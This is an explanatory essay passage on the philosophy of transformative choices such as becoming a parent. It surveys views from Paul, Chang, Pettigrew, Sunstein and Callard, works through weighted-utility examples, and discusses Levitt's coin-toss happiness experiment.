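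In her paper, Paul denies that having much younger siblings teaches anyone what parenthood is like. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued that caring for such a sibling does provide evidence of what it is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul conceded that Harman might have known what becoming a parent is like, in which case it would not have been transformative for her. This reply preserves Paul's definition of a transformative experience but leaves unclear how many prospective parents her argument applies to.

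Chang also proposes spreading probabilities over the ways an experience might turn out. Her example is Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years when an operation in 1999 partly restored his sight. She supposes that he gives seeing a 50% chance of being thrilling, 35% of being confusing and depressing, and 10% of being scary. Suppose he leaves 5% for indifference and values these outcomes at 9, 3, 2 and 5. The total is

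0.5 × 9 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 5 = 6

and he can compare this with the value of his present life. He has been thrilled and scared before, so he has some basis for the numbers. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, likewise argue that partial resemblances often let people estimate how desirable a new experience would be.

Paul anticipates this move. She says that dividing the outcomes into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" does not help, because someone who has never tasted it does not know how intense the delight or disgust would be. But May could divide "thrilling" further, into mildly and intensely thrilling, and give each a probability. To block this, Paul has to hold that people cannot reasonably limit the range of values at all, as she does in a footnote on having a child.

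That is hard to reconcile with another of Paul's concessions, that her argument does not cover experiences such as being eaten by a shark, since everyone can tell that it would be horrible. Chang infers that novelty alone does not prevent people from judging the value of an experience. Parenthood differs from a shark attack mainly in how much people's responses to it vary, and probabilities can represent that variation.

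Chang's remaining objection is that such choices are mostly not about how things feel. May's sight could bring him closer to his wife and children and make him less dependent on others, and he can value these goods without knowing what seeing is like. Paul answers in her 2019 replies that she meant the value of living a certain life, not mere sensations. For a blind man, that life might include watching sunsets with his family. She accepts that objective values matter but says they often fail to settle a choice that requires giving up something dear. Closeness to one's family counts on both views, but Chang and Paul still disagree about whether the unknown part could outweigh everything else. Villiger sides with Paul on this, though he thinks people can choose rationally and authentically by combining other people's reports with reflection on their own desires.

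Villiger's survey traces the dispute to three of Paul's assumptions: that decision theory should guide deliberation using values the person really has in mind, that what an outcome is like is central, and that a person must find this out by imagining it. Critics have rejected each of them. Some say that standard theory needs only a person's current preferences, so transformative choices are just very uncertain ones. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This casts doubt on whether new experiences are a special case, although people could be equally poor at predicting both.

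### Whether other people's reports can settle the choice

Paul considers whether a person who cannot imagine an experience could go by the evidence about how others fared. She finds the studies of parenthood mixed, with many suggesting that parents with children at home are less satisfied with their lives than other people. Someone who relied on the studies alone might have to stay childless however much she wanted a child. If the studies pointed the other way, a woman who had always expected to be miserable as a mother would have to have a child. Paul finds both results bizarre. But Chang points out that a person can treat the studies as evidence about her own future without ignoring everything else she knows about herself.

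It can be hard to know which statistics apply to one's own case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss with an invented example. Half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided about the epidural does not know that her own chance is one half. But patients face the same difficulty with any medical statistic, and it does not usually make their decisions irrational.

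Paul has since accepted that other people's reports can fill the gap in the calculation. Villiger notes that Paul even allows scientific predictions to replace imagination when they are very accurate, as with the long-term effects of heroin. In other cases, Paul thinks a choice based on reports may be rational but not authentic, because the person does not understand what she is choosing. For example, a blind man can learn from others that green would be his favourite colour without learning what green is like.

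In her 2019 replies, Paul adds a different objection. Suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is content afterwards, and that experts correctly predict the same for the next patient. The patient still has no good reason to have the operation, because the operation would produce her contentment. She is no longer ignorant of how she will feel, but she can still ask why that should count in favour of the operation now.

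## Whose values should decide when the choice will change them

Suppose a woman who would rather not have children learns, from a source she cannot doubt, that as a mother she would be glad to have them. She then faces only the conflict problem, and has to decide whether to follow her present values or the values she would have as a mother.

### Present preferences, better informed

Chang replies, on behalf of standard decision theory, that the chooser should go by her present preferences, after taking into account what she expects to prefer later. Chang imagines a woman who wants to stay childless for her career. The woman talks to friends who never wanted children and had them anyway, and looks up how many parents changed their attitude to work. If she learns that she might be ecstatic as a mother, she may now prefer to take the risk, or her preference for childlessness may only weaken.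 If she hates self-deception and learns that she might be miserable and deceive herself about it, she will want a child even less. In each case the forecast is one more fact about the options, and her present preferences determine how much it matters.

This reply needs no new rule. Almost everyone's utilities change over a lifetime, and on Chang's view a big decision differs only in how fast and how much it changes them.

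Chang contrasts the choice of whether to become a parent with two cases in which a person restricts his own later choices. Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks, so he has himself bound to the mast. He is right to overrule his later self, who will be mad. Parfit's Russian nobleman is a young socialist who expects to grow rich and conservative. He signs a contract to give his wealth to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and she promises never to do so. His older self will be sane but have different values. Chang reads Parfit as treating the younger self as the real one, and notes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's objection that the wife must wrong either her young husband or her old one. A prospective parent is unlike both men, because her childless self is no more real than the mother she would become, and both are rational. Chang therefore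 treats present preferences only as the default basis for choosing.

The problem with this default is that it lets the present self overrule the person who will live the life. Writing on OUPblog, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines being offered a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid when he turns 80. He loves the place now, so by his present values he should pay a good price for the pass, although he expects to care little for Disney World at 80. Chang's version can avoid this result, because someone who thinks ahead will usually not want to buy something he won't enjoy when he is older. But if he happens not to care now about what he will enjoy at 80, Chang's version permits him to ignore it.

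Chang herself raises a similar worry against Ullmann-Margalit. If an action is rational whenever it fits a person's utilities at the time, a person could rationally wreck all their other projects, as long as their utilities favoured it. The same worry seems to apply to the present-preference reply.

### Weighing the selves together

Pettigrew (2018) looks for a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book published the following year. He writes in the preface that he had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says his answer is to think of himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than as one unified person.

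One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so conservation would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. As a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then fit her very slightly better than conservation fits her now. Her present values therefore favour conservation, but if she judges each job by the values she would have while doing it, she should prefer the police. Pettigrew would have her take a weighted average of her present and future values, much as a committee might combine its members' views.

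The arithmetic is simple for the woman deciding about a child. Suppose that she now rates childlessness 8 and parenthood 5. If she has a child, she will later rate parenthood 9, and if she doesn't, she will later rate childlessness 7. Let w be the weight of her present self, and 1 − w the weight of whichever later self she becomes. Then

Parenthood = 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

Childlessness = 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w

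Parenthood scores higher if 9 − 4w is greater than 7 + w, which means that w, the weight given to her present self, must be below 0.4. With equal weights, childlessness scores 7.5 and parenthood 7. If her present self has a weight of 0.3, parenthood scores 7.8 and childlessness 7.3.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that her values do not change and she still rates parenthood 5 as a mother. Her expected later rating falls to 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8, and parenthood scores 7.8 − 2.8w. It now has the higher score only if w is below about 0.21. A woman who gives her present self a weight of 0.3 should have the child if she is sure of the change, but not if she is only 70% sure.

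So much depends on w, and it is hard to say what should determine it. If every year of life counts equally, the present self has almost no weight against decades of motherhood, and nearly any change that brought lasting approval of itself would win, including the lobotomy in Paul's example. Alternatively, a later self might count for less the further its values are from the present ones. Pettigrew finds this tempting when he imagines making an unchangeable will that leaves everything to a health charity in poor countries. He expects to move to the political right as he ages, and he does not want to give full weight to a future self whose views he now abhors. But he objects that such a rule is parochial, because it would stop him from ever choosing a path that led to very different values, even ones he considers reasonable.

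The woman could also set w herself, according to how much she cares about the mother she would become. Her present preferences would then determine how much her later ones count, as in Chang's reply.

A further question is whether a person's past values should count. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has now lost all interest in becoming one. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Few people would say she must give her old ambition any weight. But anyone who thinks that values she does not hold yet can count needs to explain why values she no longer holds should not.

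The sum also assumes that a 9 from the mother means the same as a 9 from the woman she used to be. But multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so neither self's scale is fixed. Suppose the mother simply scores more generously, and her 9 equals a 7 on the earlier scale. In the version where the change is certain, parenthood then scores 7 − 2w, which never exceeds 7 + w. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare the utilities of different people.

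Pettigrew considers several ways to align the value scales of a person's different selves. The zero-one rule sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but this hides the change when someone comes to care more intensely about everything. Another way is to find two fixed points, outcomes whose value stays the same through the change, which are enough to align two scales. A bad toothache might be one, but a good night's sleep probably would not, since new parents value it differently.

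### Judging by well-being

Cass Sunstein, who co-edited Ullmann-Margalit's collected papers, proposes in *Deciding to Opt* (2023) that people facing such choices should stop using preferences as the standard. If what a woman prefers depends on whether she has a child, she can't use her preferences to determine which choice is best, and she should ask which would make her life better. Sunstein thinks the answer depends on pleasure, purpose and "psychological richness", a variety of experiences and perspectives that may include some that alter one's values. Chang mentions a related idea, a "master" utility function that an ideal, fully informed self would use to rank the two sets of preferences.

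This standard explains what is wrong with the lobotomy. The patient would be content, but her life would have little purpose or variety. The standard also gives the present and later selves a common question, but they may answer it differently. A woman who values variety now and would value purpose later has two views of what makes a life good, and someone still has to weigh them. Counting value-changing experiences as a benefit also biases the decision towards opting.

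Well-being is a less helpful guide when the two selves disagree about something other than their own lives. The young nobleman wants to give away his land because he thinks the peasants should have it. He could accept that he would be better off keeping it and still want to sign the contract.

The economist Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2020) reports an experiment that gives some evidence on how people fare after a major change. In 2013 he set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. For most questions, heads meant making a change and tails meant keeping things as they were. Over about a year the site collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up and 415 about having a child. Levitt surveyed the participants again after two and six months, and about 30% also named a friend or relative he could ask.

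On decisions that separate raters judged important, getting heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to report a change. After six months, those who changed were about one point happier, on a scale from 1 to 10, than those who did not. But people who change their lives may differ in other ways from people who don't, so Levitt compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, two groups that chance had made alike beforehand. The estimates imply that the heads group was about 0.24 points happier after six months. If the coin affected happiness only by leading some people to change, that gap must come from the extra 11.2% who changed, and dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives an effect of about 2.15 points for each of them.

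| Decision | Extra share changing after heads (percentage points) | Effect of changing on happiness at six months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11.2 | +2.15 | 0.65 |
| Quitting a job | 7.0 | +5.20 | 2.31 |
| Breaking up | 15.7 | +2.70 | 1.26 |
| Having a child | 19.3 | −0.45 | 1.29 |

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes, since people close to undecided should on average do equally well either way. The overall effect is statistically significant, but plausible values range from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. After two months, the effect was only 0.55 points and not significant. The 5.2-point rise from quitting a job is too large to take literally. The participants were mostly young, male, highly educated followers of Levitt's popular work, and were willing to consult a coin toss. We can learn almost nothing about parenthood from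 the result for having a child, because anyone who conceived after the toss would still have been pregnant at six months.

If Sunstein is right that well-being is the standard, Levitt's results are relevant, at least to the happiness part of it. They suggest that someone who is torn over leaving a job or a partner should lean towards leaving. They are much less relevant to the conflict problem. Many of the participants were nearly indifferent, so a small expected gain in happiness could decide the matter without overriding a strong present preference. Old Person, who dreaded becoming a boring father, did have a strong present preference.

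The happiness reports also come from people after the change. In the 2016 working paper of the same title, Levitt checks whether they might be deceiving themselves by comparing their answters with their friends' answers. After six months, the friends' ratings showed almost the same gap between people who had changed and people who had not (0.64 points, against 0.635 in the participants' own ratings). This is good evidence that the happiness was real, but even guaranteed happiness need not have settled the matter for Old Person. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's similar worry that people may approve of having been nudged into a decision only because the decision changed their values.

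### Working towards a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks we should look at how people gradually acquire values rather than at a single moment of choice. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work towards values they only partly grasp. A student signs up for a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music has something she can't yet hear. At first she may have to promise herself a treat for staying awake. She knows she doesn't yet listen for the reasons a music lover does, and she expects to understand her own reasons better as she learns. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person does not fully have.

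On this account the student's later self has some authority over her present one, since she is trying to see what that later self will see. She does not have to choose between two complete sets of values, because she already holds the new ones imperfectly. Many people come to parenthood this way. They spend time with other people's children, imagine a family and gradually make room for one, so they decide to try for a baby partway through a process that began long before. They may take the same small steps that Ullmann-Margalit recommends, but for them the steps are a way of learning to value something as well as a way of testing it.

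Pettigrew's Giang fits this description well. He values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, and he expects to if he spends more time with his friend Gail. Pettigrew's Fernando does not fit it. He can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money, and he has no wish to learn to see things that way. Callard's account gives him no reason to defer to his later self. It explains how people can rationally acquire values they aspire to, but in the sharpest conflicts, people foresee acquiring values they don't want.

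### Creating a reason by committing

Chang agrees that the usual picture is incomplete, but she thinks it overlooks how a choice can itself create reasons. Standard theories assume that reasons exist before the choice and that choosing something cannot by itself give anyone a reason to choose it, since otherwise people could justify anything just by deciding to do it. Chang rejects this assumption for cases in which the reasons people already have, which she calls "given" reasons, do not settle what to do.

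They run out when two options are "on a par", which is different from being equally good. Suppose that having a child is neither better nor worse for a woman than remaining childless. If the two were equally good, any small improvement, such as a part-time nanny, would make having the child better. Often it would not, because the two lives are good in such different ways that a slight improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other. Chang thinks this is true for many people deciding whether to have children, and that it explains why tossing a coin over the decision seems odd, although 415 of the tosses on Levitt's website were about whether to have a child.

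Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can put her will behind some feature of one of them, such as the bond between parent and child. This commitment gives her a new reason, and she may then have most reason to have the child. It also transforms her before any child arrives, because until she committed she was someone for whom the two lives were on a par. She may also choose without committing, by following her friends, giving in to fear or picking arbitrarily. Chang calls some of these ways of choosing "drifting", a broader use of the word than Ullmann-Margalit's. When a person chooses without committing, any transformation comes from later events and is not her own doing.

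People cannot create whatever reasons they like by committing to something, because given reasons come first. If motherhood would make a woman suicidal, committing to it cannot give her most reason to become a mother. Some of Chang's examples may not fit this restriction. She writes that Gauguin created a reason to pursue his art when he left his wife and children for Tahiti. On her account, this could give him most reason to go only if his given reasons for staying and leaving were on a par, which is open to dispute.

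Chang's proposal bears on the conflict problem because she thinks two incompatible rankings can both be rational if the options are on a par. Neither the childless woman nor the mother has to be mistaken, and the woman can settle the matter by committing to one of the two lives. But before she commits, she has no more reason to commit to one than to the other. If she wanted to know which values to follow, Chang's answer is that she may decide. This is close to Ullmann-Margalit's view that people make their most fundamental choices without appeal to reasons. Chang would reply that creating reasons is part of being a rational agent.

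Making a commitment also does not give people control over what later events do to them. Chang opens her paper with a joke about an angel who offers the head of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom and is transformed, but only sits staring at the table. When a colleague urges her to say something, she says she should have taken the money.
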